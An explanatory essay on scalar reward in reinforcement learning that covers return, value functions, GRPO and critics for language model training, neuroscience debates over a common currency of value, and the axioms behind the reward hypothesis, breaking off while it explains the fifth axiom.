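# Scalar reward as a single currency of value in reinforcement learning

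## Reward, return and value in a learner that works by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error, rather than by being shown the correct action. It tries something, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to make higher rewards more likely. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, walking robots and large language models in this way. Because the reward is a scalar, or single number, it has to cover everything about an outcome that matters to the task, such as speed, safety and cost. Writers in economics and neuroscience similarly speak of a "common currency" of value, a single scale for comparing the worth of different options. The word "currency" suggests more than a scale, however, so judging how far it fits requires some definitions.

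### The loop and its terms

The agent is the whole learner, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes and produces a reward and a new observation. An observation may leave out much of the environment's state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door can occur in many places, each of which may require a different move, so the agent has to keep some internal record of what it has seen. Theory usually starts with the easier case, in which the observation reveals the full state.

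A state, in the strict sense, contains everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, express this with one function:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\ R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\}$$

This is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to the next state *s′* and the reward *r*. Nothing earlier than *s* and *a* appears in it. An environment of this kind is a Markov decision process. The agent's side of the loop is its policy, the probability of each action in each state:

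$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr\{A_t=a \mid S_t=s\}$$

The reward $R_{t+1}$ is a real number that follows the action $A_t$. States and actions can be long lists, but the reward is always one number. In Sutton and Barto's example of a bioreactor, a vat that produces chemicals, the state combines sensor readings with the ingredients in the vat, and the action sets a target temperature and a stirring rate. The reward is the rate at which the vat produces the useful chemical. In another of their examples, an office robot that collects empty drink cans gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Whoever chose those figures decided that one rescue cancels out three cans. The reward hypothesis is the claim, open to dispute, that any goal can be expressed in this form. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits the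 hypothesis to Sutton and Littman.

Sutton and Barto place the calculation of reward outside the agent because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. They do this even for an animal, whose own body presumably calculates the reward. The boundary between agent and environment therefore marks the limit of the agent's control, which may differ from the physical boundary of an animal's or robot's body.

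An agent that pursued only the next reward would do badly wherever a good result takes several steps. Its objective is the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and, as Murphy explains, has two functions. It keeps the sum finite when the process has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. It also gives more weight to early success. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, in which case discounting expresses uncertainty about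 the future more than impatience.

Value is the return that one can expect. It comes in two forms, one for a state and one for an action in a state:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t=s], \qquad q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a]$$

The subscript $\pi$ is there because future rewards depend on how the agent will act. These formulas define exact quantities, which an agent seldom knows. In practice, it learns estimates of them. Researchers also call these estimates "value functions".

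### Three states in a row

An agent always moves through three states in the order A, B, C. It receives a reward of 0 for leaving A or B and a reward of 10 for leaving C, which ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. The end of the run has a value of 0 because no reward follows it. The values of the three states are easiest to find by working backwards from there, since each state's value equals the next reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state.

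| State | Reward on leaving | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |

The rule is the Bellman equation in its simplest form, with no chance events to average over. An agent that does not know the layout in advance has to learn the same values from experience, for instance by averaging the returns that followed each state.

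The agent receives rewards but can only predict values. Leaving A brings no reward, but A has a value of 8.1 because of the reward two steps later. If someone removes that reward, the agent receives 0 the next time it leaves C, but its stored estimates of 8.1, 9 and 10 for A, B and C stay wrong until further learning corrects them. A value can also change when the policy changes and the rewards don't. If the agent starts standing still in A half the time, the value of A satisfies $v = 0.5 \times 0.9v + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 9$, which gives about 7.4. The prediction for A has to fall because the agent now tends to reach the reward later.

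Value can also be lower than the next reward. In an example grid from Sutton and Barto, every move out of one special square gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to a square near the edge, where bumping into the wall gives a reward of −1. If the agent moves at random, with the same discount factor of 0.9, the value of the special square is only 8.8. A second special square gives a reward of 5 but leads to a better location, so its value is 5.3, slightly more than its immediate reward.

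### What reward is not

Economists use the word "utility" for a number that represents preferences, so if a person prefers tea to coffee, tea gets the higher number. The preferences come first, and an observer infers the number from them. The review *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* takes a person's choice of option A over option B as evidence that A has the higher value for that person. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually writes down the reward first, and training then brings the agent's choices into line with it.

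Murphy treats maximising expected reward over time as a case of maximising expected utility. The return then corresponds to the utility of a whole course of events, and each reward is only part of it. Adding 2 to the utility of every possible outcome leaves all preferences unchanged, but adding 2 to the reward on every step may change them. Suppose the agent in the three-state example can also wait in C. With the extra 2, leaving at once gives a return of 12, whereas waiting forever gives 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy is now never to finish. In a task without an end, the same change would be harmless because it would raise the value of every state by the same amount.

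Pleasure is a separate matter, though textbooks offer pleasure and pain as analogies for reward. In the 1980s, the dominant theory in neuroscience held that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes how its writers believed this too, until experiments on animals' immediate reactions to tastes changed their minds. The theory also fit addiction poorly. If drug use made the dopamine system more sensitive, and dopamine was pleasure, then addicts should have been able to take less of the drug for the same enjoyment, but no one described addicts this way. The alternative theory separates "wanting" a reward from "liking" it, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* cites 30 years of animal studies and 15 years of human findings in support of it.

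The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls does not accept so sharp a separation. In his theory, which *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out, a single genetically specified reward accounts for both the effort to obtain something and the emotion on receiving it. This dispute is about brains. The definitions of reward, return and value contain no term for a feeling, and the can-collecting robot does not need feelings to learn.

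Reward resembles money in that both put unlike things on one scale, but an agent cannot buy anything with its reward. Brain research treats money as one of the goods that have a value. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports a study in which participants traded money for the sight of attractive faces, while activity in a region at the front of the brain tracked the exchange rate between the two. A trading program may have profit as its reward, but the reward then measures money just as it might measure cans or chemicals.

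### Learners without a value function

Almost every classical method estimates values, but several successful methods learn from the scalar reward without a value function. In evolution strategies, a program makes many slightly altered copies of a policy, runs each one, and shifts the policy towards the alterations that earned more total reward, without estimating the value of any state. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this approach to adjust all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. They report that it handled long delays before the reward better than established reinforcement learning methods did.

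The more common methods for training language models have varied in whether they learn a value function. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes a setting in which the state is the text so far and each action adds one token, a word or a piece of a word. The completed response receives a single reward, every step before the end receives zero, and the discount factor is commonly 1. Some methods train a value function, called a critic, alongside the policy to estimate the final reward at each point in the text. Developers discard the critic after training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is correct and receives 1, and the others receive 0, the average is 0.25, so every token of the correct answer gets a score of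 +0.75 and every token of the wrong answers gets −0.25. The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards in the group. Training then makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, most open-source developers dropped critics, but interest in them has since revived. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs and found no overall winner. Critics generally helped when each update used few attempts. On short mathematics problems, GRPO overtook the most critic-dependent variant once each update used 1,024 attempts. On long tasks at a computer terminal, it only matched that variant, at 2,048 attempts per update. Both approaches aimed to raise the expected reward of an attempt, and the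 critic affected only how accurately each update pointed in that direction.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), however, cites a finding that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. This is plausible because the average of 0.25 in the example is a rough estimate of the expected return from that prompt. But GRPO stores no function that would carry the estimate over to other prompts. The single number is primarily part of the objective, and a value function is one tool, often a good one, for pursuing that objective.

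### Three things a currency can do

The word "currency" conflates three roles. The first is a scale for comparison. An agent that estimates the left path at 9 and the right at 7 can choose the left, whatever each path leads to. The second is a teaching signal, a number that determines how far and in which direction learning changes the agent. The third is a means of payment, which the payer no longer has after paying.

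Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, separates the first two of these by asking whether the currency operates at the moment of decision or during learning. He is answering the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, who argue that some agents choose without calculating values. An agent that learns to play rock, paper, scissors by policy gradient, a family of methods that adjust the policy directly, ends up with a probability of one third for each move, and no one could infer a value from those probabilities. Sripada grants this but replies that the agent used a scalar to learn them, because the total reward from each round of play set the size and direction of every adjustment. The reply is sound for learning, but it concedes that such an agent can act without a common scale. Conversely, a planning program with fixed values for every outcome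 compares options on one scale without learning anything.

Definitions of a common currency differ. *Representations of Value in the Brain* defines it as a metric for the value of options, so a common scale is enough. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* holds that the brain represents rewards on a common scale "but not in a common currency", because to act appropriately an animal must still know whether it is pursuing food or warmth. In the brain-imaging study behind that claim, a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced activity over the same range.

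Neither usage involves payment. Sripada calls value a "medium of exchange", but nothing is transferred in his account, or in ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent at the fork uses up neither estimate when it compares 9 with 7. The reward of 10 at the end of the three-state row can raise the estimates for A, B and C together, and crediting B leaves no less for A. With payment, a subsystem that spent 9 on the right to act would have 9 less to spend on its next attempt. Payment also requires a balance for each subsystem, a rule for transfers and a source of new funds. The definitions of reward, return and value supply none of these, so designers of bidding systems, in which the parts of an agent pay one another for control, have to add them all. Showing that an agent needs a common scale or a single teaching signal therefore does not show that its subsystems should pay each other.

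## Why choosing between unlike options seems to need a common scale

The word "currency" implies at least a common scale, and the usual argument for one starts from the body. An animal or a robot has one set of limbs, but several of its subsystems may propose different movements at the same moment, and only one can go ahead. To choose consistently, the agent needs to rank all the proposals, and numbers can express that ranking. When the results of an action are uncertain, the size of the differences between those numbers must matter too, not just their order. Each step in this argument adds an assumption, and even if all the assumptions hold, it doesn't follow that the agent represents these numbers internally.

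### From one body to one ranking

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, illustrate the conflict with an imaginary animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. The urgency of each behaviour depends on conditions outside the animal, such as food in view, and inside it, such as low energy reserves. Feeding should give way to drinking as thirst grows, and even a faint sign of a predator should interrupt both. The limit applies to each set of muscles rather than to the whole body, since people can walk and chew gum at once. But choosing actions separately for each set of muscles could still produce foolish combinations, such as walking forwards while looking backwards, so Redgrave and colleagues add a higher level of selection that decides which combinations are appropriate.

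The options also differ in kind. In *The Descent of Preferences*, the philosopher Spurrett (2018) points out that an action can use up energy, water, salt and time, put the animal at risk, and keep it from doing something else. In return, the animal may get food, rest, a mate or nest material. Which action is best depends on the animal's needs and surroundings, both of which keep changing.

An agent could try to compare proposals two at a time, without ranking them all, but it could then end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* shows how easily this can happen with three apartments. The table gives each apartment's rank on three attributes, where 1 is best.

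| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apartment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Apartment 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a tenant prefers whichever of two apartments wins on more attributes. Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size, Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent, and Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size. If the tenant starts in Apartment 1, they would pay, say, $10 to swap it for Apartment 3, another $10 to swap that for Apartment 2, and another $10 to get back to Apartment 1. They would then have the same apartment and $30 less, and would accept the same three trades again. Economists say that others could use such a person as a "money pump". This is a large part of why most economists require preferences to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. If an agent with transitive preferences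 can also compare every pair of options, its preferences form a ranking.

The money pump shows that cyclic preferences could lose someone money, but not that they usually do. Someone has to spot the cycle and offer the trades in the right order, and the victim has to keep accepting. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* finds little evidence that such inconsistency harms people's wealth, health or happiness. Real choosers also seem to be systematically inconsistent. *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014) explains that behavioural psychologists find the value of a reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. A preference between a small early reward and a large late one can then flip just because time passes, and repeated choices can produce a cycle. So the demand for a full ranking of options is better supported as advice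 to a designer than as a description of how animals choose.

### What the numbers have to mean

Suppose an animal prefers feasting to grazing and grazing to hiding. This ranking can be represented by the numbers 2, 1 and 0, or equally well by 10, 1 and 0, because only their order matters. Such a scale is called ordinal. Any ranking of a finite list of options can be represented this way, but a ranking over a continuous range may not be. For example, an agent might always prefer the safer of two options, however small the difference, and consider food only when they are equally safe. If safety and food both vary continuously, it is impossible to reproduce that ranking by giving each option a single real number.

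When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough to determine the best choice. Suppose the animal can graze for certain or take a risk that leads to a feast with probability 0.2 and to hiding otherwise. If feasting, grazing and hiding have values of 2, 1 and 0, the risky option has an expected value of 0.4, so grazing is better. If feasting instead has a value of 10, the risky option has an expected value of 2, so it is better than grazing. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

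A cardinal scale is one on which such differences are meaningful. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so the agent can replace every value $u$ with $au+b$, where $a$ is positive, without changing any choice. For example, doubling the values 10, 1 and 0 and then adding 5 gives 25, 7 and 5. The risky option is now worth 9 and grazing 7, so the agent still chooses the risky option. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions under which an agent's choices between gambles determine a scale of this kind. Even in a world without chance, a reinforcement learner needs more than a ranking, because it adds up rewards over time and sums of ranks are meaningless.

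Magnitudes also matter when each subsystem ranks the options itself. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voters that applies equally to subsystems or attributes. With three or more options, no rule can produce a transitive overall ranking from every possible set of individual rankings while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must rank *x* above *y* whenever all the individual rankings do, its ordering of *x* and *y* must depend only on how the individual rankings order those two, and no single voter, subsystem or attribute may determine the result in every case.

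*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* uses the theorem to explain people's inconsistencies. It argues that people have no universal scale of value and must rely on ranks alone, which makes reversals inevitable. In one example, three apartments are compared on seven attributes. Apartment 1 ranks first on three attributes, more than either of the others, but once Apartment 2 is off the market, Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on four of the seven.

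For a designer, the theorem implies that if an agent has to choose consistently and no subsystem may always prevail, the subsystems must convey how much better one option is than another, on scales that the agent can compare. This is a stronger argument for a common scale than the bottleneck at the muscles, which requires only that some option be selected.

### Fitness, pleasure, reward and salience

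Researchers have made this argument using several different quantities as the common scale. The physiologist Charles Sherrington called the shared route to the muscles the "final common path", and in 1975 the ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly applied the idea to whole behaviours. In Spurrett's summary, such a bottleneck makes it more likely that a unified representation of value helps determine how an animal uses its body, though the bottleneck alone cannot establish this.

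In 1986, the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston wanted a common currency for another purpose, to explain behaviour by its evolutionary advantage. This means comparing unlike actions by their effect on fitness, roughly the number of descendants an animal leaves. Until then, the field's main successes had used narrower quantities, such as the net rate at which a foraging animal takes in energy. In McNamara and Houston's argument, the biologist needs the common scale, but the animal may not have one.

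In 1992, the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure is the common currency, and that people and animals resolve conflicts between their needs by maximising it. Spurrett mentions mountaineering as a difficulty for such views, since climbers seek out an activity that involves considerable pain. The separation of "wanting" from "liking" is another difficulty, because if it is possible to want something without liking it, pleasure may not drive the choice.

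Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover argued in 1996 that orderly choice requires a brain to represent the utility of all competing options on a single dimension. Their evidence came from experiments in which rats chose between pleasant tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain. How a rat divided its behaviour between them depended on what it would give up by not choosing the alternative. Rats also valued a combination of taste and stimulation at approximately the sum of the two parts. An ordinal scale can't represent such a sum because it only ranks options.

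Redgrave and colleagues asked where in the brain such a comparison could take place. They started by counting the connections that different designs would need. If each of *n* competing systems inhibits all the others directly, the network needs *n*(*n* − 1) connections. A central selector needs only 2*n*, one to and one from each competitor. With ten competitors, that is 90 connections against 20, and an eleventh would add 20 connections to the first network but only two to the second. They proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of linked structures deep in the brain, are the central selector in vertebrates, although they expected a good deal of selection to happen elsewhere.

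In the proposed selector, the output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the circuits that produce movement. When one proposal wins, the inhibition on its channel lifts so the movement can proceed, while the inhibition on rival channels stays the same or increases. Drug experiments support this part of the account. When a drug removed the inhibition in rats, they seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers, and they bit it if they could.

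To choose an action, the selector must compare the salience, or urgency, of all the proposals in a common currency. Redgrave and colleagues suggested that the pattern of activity in a group of neurons specifies the action and the overall intensity of firing gives its salience. They called this an interesting possibility, and their evidence for it was thin, including a finding that the overall strength of activity in a monkey's motor cortex influenced when the monkey moved rather than where.

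Salience also contains less information than value. Choosing the strongest signal requires only a ranking, so it does not matter how far that signal leads or what return the animal could expect over the next hour. An animal that strictly followed salience would keep switching between eating and drinking when hunger and thirst were evenly matched, because a little food would make thirst the stronger signal and a little water would reverse this. The account therefore includes positive feedback that favours whichever behaviour is already under way.

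### Behaviour that fits a scale and systems that use one

Fitness, pleasure, reward and salience do not always coincide. Animals will work for calorie-free sweeteners, which are rewarding but add nothing to fitness. Spurrett argues that claims about a common currency also differ in type. An "ultimate" currency is a scale that an observer can fit to an agent's behaviour. A "proximal" currency is a set of states inside the agent that carry information about value and are used to select its actions. Fitness in McNamara and Houston's argument is an ultimate currency, whereas Shizgal and Conover claimed to have found a proximal one. A conventional chess program has a proximal currency because it gives each position a number and picks its move by comparing the numbers. So does a reinforcement learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value.

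An animal can act as if it values one thing above another without representing value. The giant sea slug eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them. An observer could say that it values its offspring above a meal, but egg-laying releases a hormone that stops the mouth from moving, and Spurrett sees no representation of value in this mechanism. Similarly, many birds lay close to the number of eggs that would give them the most surviving young over a lifetime, yet there is little reason to think anyone could change that number by rewarding or punishing a bird.

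Economists have long accepted that their models can describe orderly choices without showing that the chooser uses an internal scale. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), recall Milton Friedman's comparison of a consumer with expert billiards players, who make shots as if they had mastered geometry but do not need that knowledge. Inferring an internal scale from orderly choice is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as good as the case against other mechanisms that could produce the same choices.

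### Rules and learned policies

One such mechanism is a fixed order of priority. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots in layers, each linking sensors directly to a behaviour. A higher layer could suppress the output of a lower one, but not the reverse. These robots responded quickly and did not need to represent values. A strict priority rule can also avoid the money pump. A tenant who looked only at location would rank the apartments 1, 2, 3 without a cycle, because one attribute would decide every case.

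A fixed priority does not account for amounts. If escape always came before feeding, a starving animal would hide at every rustle of leaves. A designer can add exceptions, such as "unless energy is very low", but the exceptions multiply. Ten kinds of good form 45 pairs, each of which may need its own rule of exchange, whereas a common scale needs only ten valuations. Redgrave and colleagues note that the right order of priority becomes hard to find as a robot's control system grows more complex. Sripada gives the name "How else?" to the argument that encoding so many trade-offs would be impractical without a single value.

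This argument is about efficiency, and it allows exceptions. Spurrett defends a similar conclusion, that representing values lets an animal select actions efficiently when its environment is complex and it has many behaviours with different demands and benefits. He does not expect the scale to cover every choice. An animal might have detailed preferences among foods but use some simpler means to switch between foraging and other activities.

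People can use more flexible rules than a sea slug, such as the "priority heuristic". A person using it compares the options on the most important attribute and chooses if the difference is large enough, or otherwise moves to the next attribute. They have to judge magnitudes within each attribute, but they never combine them into an overall value for any option. According to Hayden and Niv, this rule reproduces many known departures from standard economic theory, including some cyclic preferences. They also cite laboratory studies in which participants decided what information to uncover, and tended to compare all the options on one attribute before looking at the next instead of working out a total for each option in turn.

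Hayden and Niv's example of honeybees is less convincing. When a swarm is choosing a home, each scout checks only three or four of about 20 relevant features of a site before it returns and signals how good the site is. These signals then attract supporters to the competing sites. Hayden and Niv are right that no bee calculates the full value of any site, but the signals put all the sites on one scale of strength, which looks more like a crude common currency than the absence of one.

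An agent that learns a policy directly can do without even a stored scale of value for its actions. Hayden and Niv consider an agent with four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. In an actor-critic method, the policy, called the actor, stores only a tendency to take each action. These tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. This policy is optimal, but nothing in the actor shows that two drops are better than one. If the two best actions became unavailable, the actor would have no basis for choosing between the other two until it had learned again. Storing no scale for its actions saves the agent work when it chooses, but makes it less flexible when the options change.

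In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options gave rewards more often, and which of another two led to punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, although it sometimes brought a punishment and the other sometimes brought a reward. Hayden and Niv take this as evidence that people had learned policies, since they had come to favour one option in each pair and avoid the other. But people would make the same choice if they had learned each option's value relative to the other option in its pair. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence against a scale that stays the same across situations than against values altogether.

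### The dispute over value in the brain

Anyone with access to a program's code can check whether it stores values, but researchers have to infer from recordings whether a brain does. *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods* (Chib, Rangel and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Participants in the scanner made real decisions about buying food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Chib and colleagues found that activity in a single area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, rose and fell with each person's valuations in all three categories.

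That result fits a common scale, but an fMRI signal pools the activity of many neurons, so adjacent but separate groups of neurons for food and for gambles could produce the same overlap. *Category-dependent and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (McNamee, Rangel and O’Doherty, 2013) reports both shared codes and codes specific to one category. *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* reports overlapping activity for goods that people buy for pleasure and for use, but in a deeper region, the ventral striatum. In macaques, *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making* (Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues, 2017) reports that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also reflected the value of choices, but with the relationship inverted. A signal whose direction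 can change between species or tasks may still carry information about value, but it is harder to interpret as a direct measure of value.

Recordings from single neurons avoid the problem of pooling. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, that respond to an odour associated with a juice. The response weakens after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, although the odour is the same, as one would expect if the neurons encode the juice's current value to the animal.

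Hayden and Niv accept that such signals correlate with value and that a brain can calculate values when it needs to, but they deny that it does so by default. By value they mean a number that an option has regardless of the alternatives. In an early study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Some later recordings found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv say that in most findings the responses depend on the alternatives. In the same region, some neurons become more active as value rises, others become less active, and most show no relationship with value. Neurons that encode the identity of each option could produce this pattern if an experiment used only a few options. Attention, arousal and planned movements also vary with value, so they could produce the correlation too.

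Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether neurons encode value on an additive scale, and a positive result would be unlikely to arise by chance. In one experiment, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis offered monkeys four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 millilitres, and could tell from neural activity which amount was on offer. But the neurons might have been encoding the amounts as four different outcomes, not as more or less of one quantity. If they encoded value on an additive scale, a new combination of two 0.05 ml offers should produce activity similar to that for a single 0.10 ml offer. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this. Shizgal and Conover had found approximate addition in rats' choices, but evidence from neurons was still missing.

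Behaviour also provides evidence against a stored scale. If people consulted one internal value for each option, they should rank the options in the same order however their preferences are measured. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the order can change with the method. In their best-known example, people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, but ask a higher price to sell the second bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people construct a preference when asked for it, so the way they are asked affects the result.

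### A more limited common currency

In a 2026 reply, Sripada concedes that inconsistent choices refute a theory in which one fixed utility function describes all of a person's preferences. He instead claims that a mechanism produces preferences by assembling information on a common scale, in a way that can depend on context.

Sripada illustrates this with two job candidates who are about equally popular, the first with the better personality and the second with the better work ethic. When a third candidate who closely resembles the first joins the list, support for the first falls sharply, while support for the second hardly changes. In the model he favours, attention moves at random between the two attributes, and each candidate accumulates points from comparisons with the others until one reaches a threshold. The two similar candidates gain together when attention falls on personality,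 so they split those wins, while the dissimilar candidate gains alone when it falls on work ethic. A common scale can therefore produce the inconsistency that critics regard as evidence against it.

The reply preserves the common scale as a mechanism but weakens the argument that consistency requires one. If the numbers on the scale depend on which options are present and where attention falls, the agent can compare unlike options within one decision and still contradict itself across several. It may even be open to a money pump.

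Sripada proposes that an agent can resolve conflicts between its subsystems by valuing the subsystems themselves on a common scale, even when they share no scale for the options. Suppose one subsystem estimates option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another has learned a policy that simply recommends B. The agent cannot weigh a recommendation against a difference of 8, but it can estimate how well it would do by following each subsystem, based on their past accuracy, speed and processing demands, and then follow the better one. Heuristics fit the same scheme, because a person can learn which shortcut works best in which situation and then apply it without calculating the value of any option. Sripada cites experiments in which larger incentives led people to use more demanding decision methods, but only where those methods improved accuracy, though he does not regard the evidence as decisive.

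## When a goal can be written as one reward

A common scale lets an agent compare its options. With a reward, the designer also has to assign numbers to single steps so that they add up to the right ranking of whole courses of action. The reward hypothesis is the claim that this is possible for every goal, so that anything people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number. If a reward fails to capture a goal, the designer has picked the wrong numbers, unless the hypothesis is false and no numbers would work for that goal.

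*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. It explains that if the hypothesis is true and intelligence is, as John McCarthy defined it, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. The reward hypothesis is separate from Silver and colleagues' later claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, a claim Vamplew and colleagues reject.

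### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did. Given two histories, the relation determines whether one is better or both are equally good. Because chance affects what happens, the relation also has to cover probability distributions over histories, such as a 90% chance of an on-time taxi ride and a 10% chance of a breakdown. The environment limits which histories, and which distributions over them, a policy can bring about, but it is not part of the goal.

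Two further assumptions connect goals to rewards. A goal favours one policy over another if, from some time onwards, it favours the distribution over histories that the policy has produced so far. A reward favours one policy over another if, from some time onwards, the policy's expected sum of rewards is at least as high. Under these assumptions, the hypothesis is that every goal has a reward and a discount factor that together rank all policies as the goal does.

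The discount factor may differ from step to step, so it is written $\gamma(t)$, where $t$ now stands for a step consisting of one observation and one action. A value of 0 means nothing after the step counts, as at the end of a game, while a constant 0.9 gives the ordinary discounted return. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats these two assumptions as one possible account of how value relates to preference and leaves a full exploration of the alternatives to future work.

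### Four axioms that produce a scalar

The first four conditions are the ones that von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down for choices between gambles.

Completeness requires the goal to rank any two distributions, either one above the other or both as equally good. Liking an apple and a banana equally satisfies this requirement, but having no view on how they compare does not.

Transitivity rules out cycles like the one that kept the tenant paying to move around the same three apartments.

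Independence concerns how a preference between two options carries over to larger gambles that include them. Suppose a person prefers an apple to a banana. One coin gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails. Another coin, with the same chance of heads, gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Independence requires the person to prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted, because the gambles differ only in what heads gives.

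Under the continuity axiom, if a passenger ranks arriving on time above arriving late, and arriving late above being injured, then some gamble between arriving on time and being injured must be exactly as good as arriving late for certain. The chance of injury in that gamble may be one in a billion. A passenger who would accept no chance of injury, however small, to avoid being late violates the axiom.

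When a goal satisfies all four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that each history $h$ can be given a utility $u(h)$ such that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility. Roughly speaking, completeness and transitivity provide the ranking. Continuity keeps any outcome from being infinitely more important than another, so one real number is enough. Independence makes the utility of a gamble the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

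A scalar reward already follows from this. If the agent has the history $h$ behind it and then takes the step $t$, the reward can be the change in utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Suppose a robot picks up a letter and delivers it, and the utility rises from 0 to 2 at the pick-up and to 10 at the delivery. Each reward is the change in utility, so the rewards are 2 and 8, which add up to the final utility of 10. The rewards add up to the final utility for any history, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. Bowling and colleagues therefore say that the reward hypothesis is trivially true with only these four axioms.

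However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened. The robot receives 8 for arriving at the office if it picked up the letter earlier, and perhaps nothing if it did not. In general, whoever calculates the reward has to remember the entire history. With only four possibilities at each step, there are more than a million histories of ten steps.

### The axiom that makes the reward Markov

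A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write $t \cdot A$ for the distribution $A$ with the step $t$ placed in front of every history, and ~ for "equally good". The axiom says that for all distributions $A$ and $B$ and every step $t$:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

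The formula is simplest when $\gamma(t)$ is 1, because both weights are then one half. Suppose a traveller has an even chance of going to the beach or the dentist, and one of the two trips will begin with an hour's wait at the station. The axiom requires the traveller not to care which trip has the wait. They may much prefer the beach, but the chance of waiting is the same either way, and the wait must not make either trip better or worse in itself.

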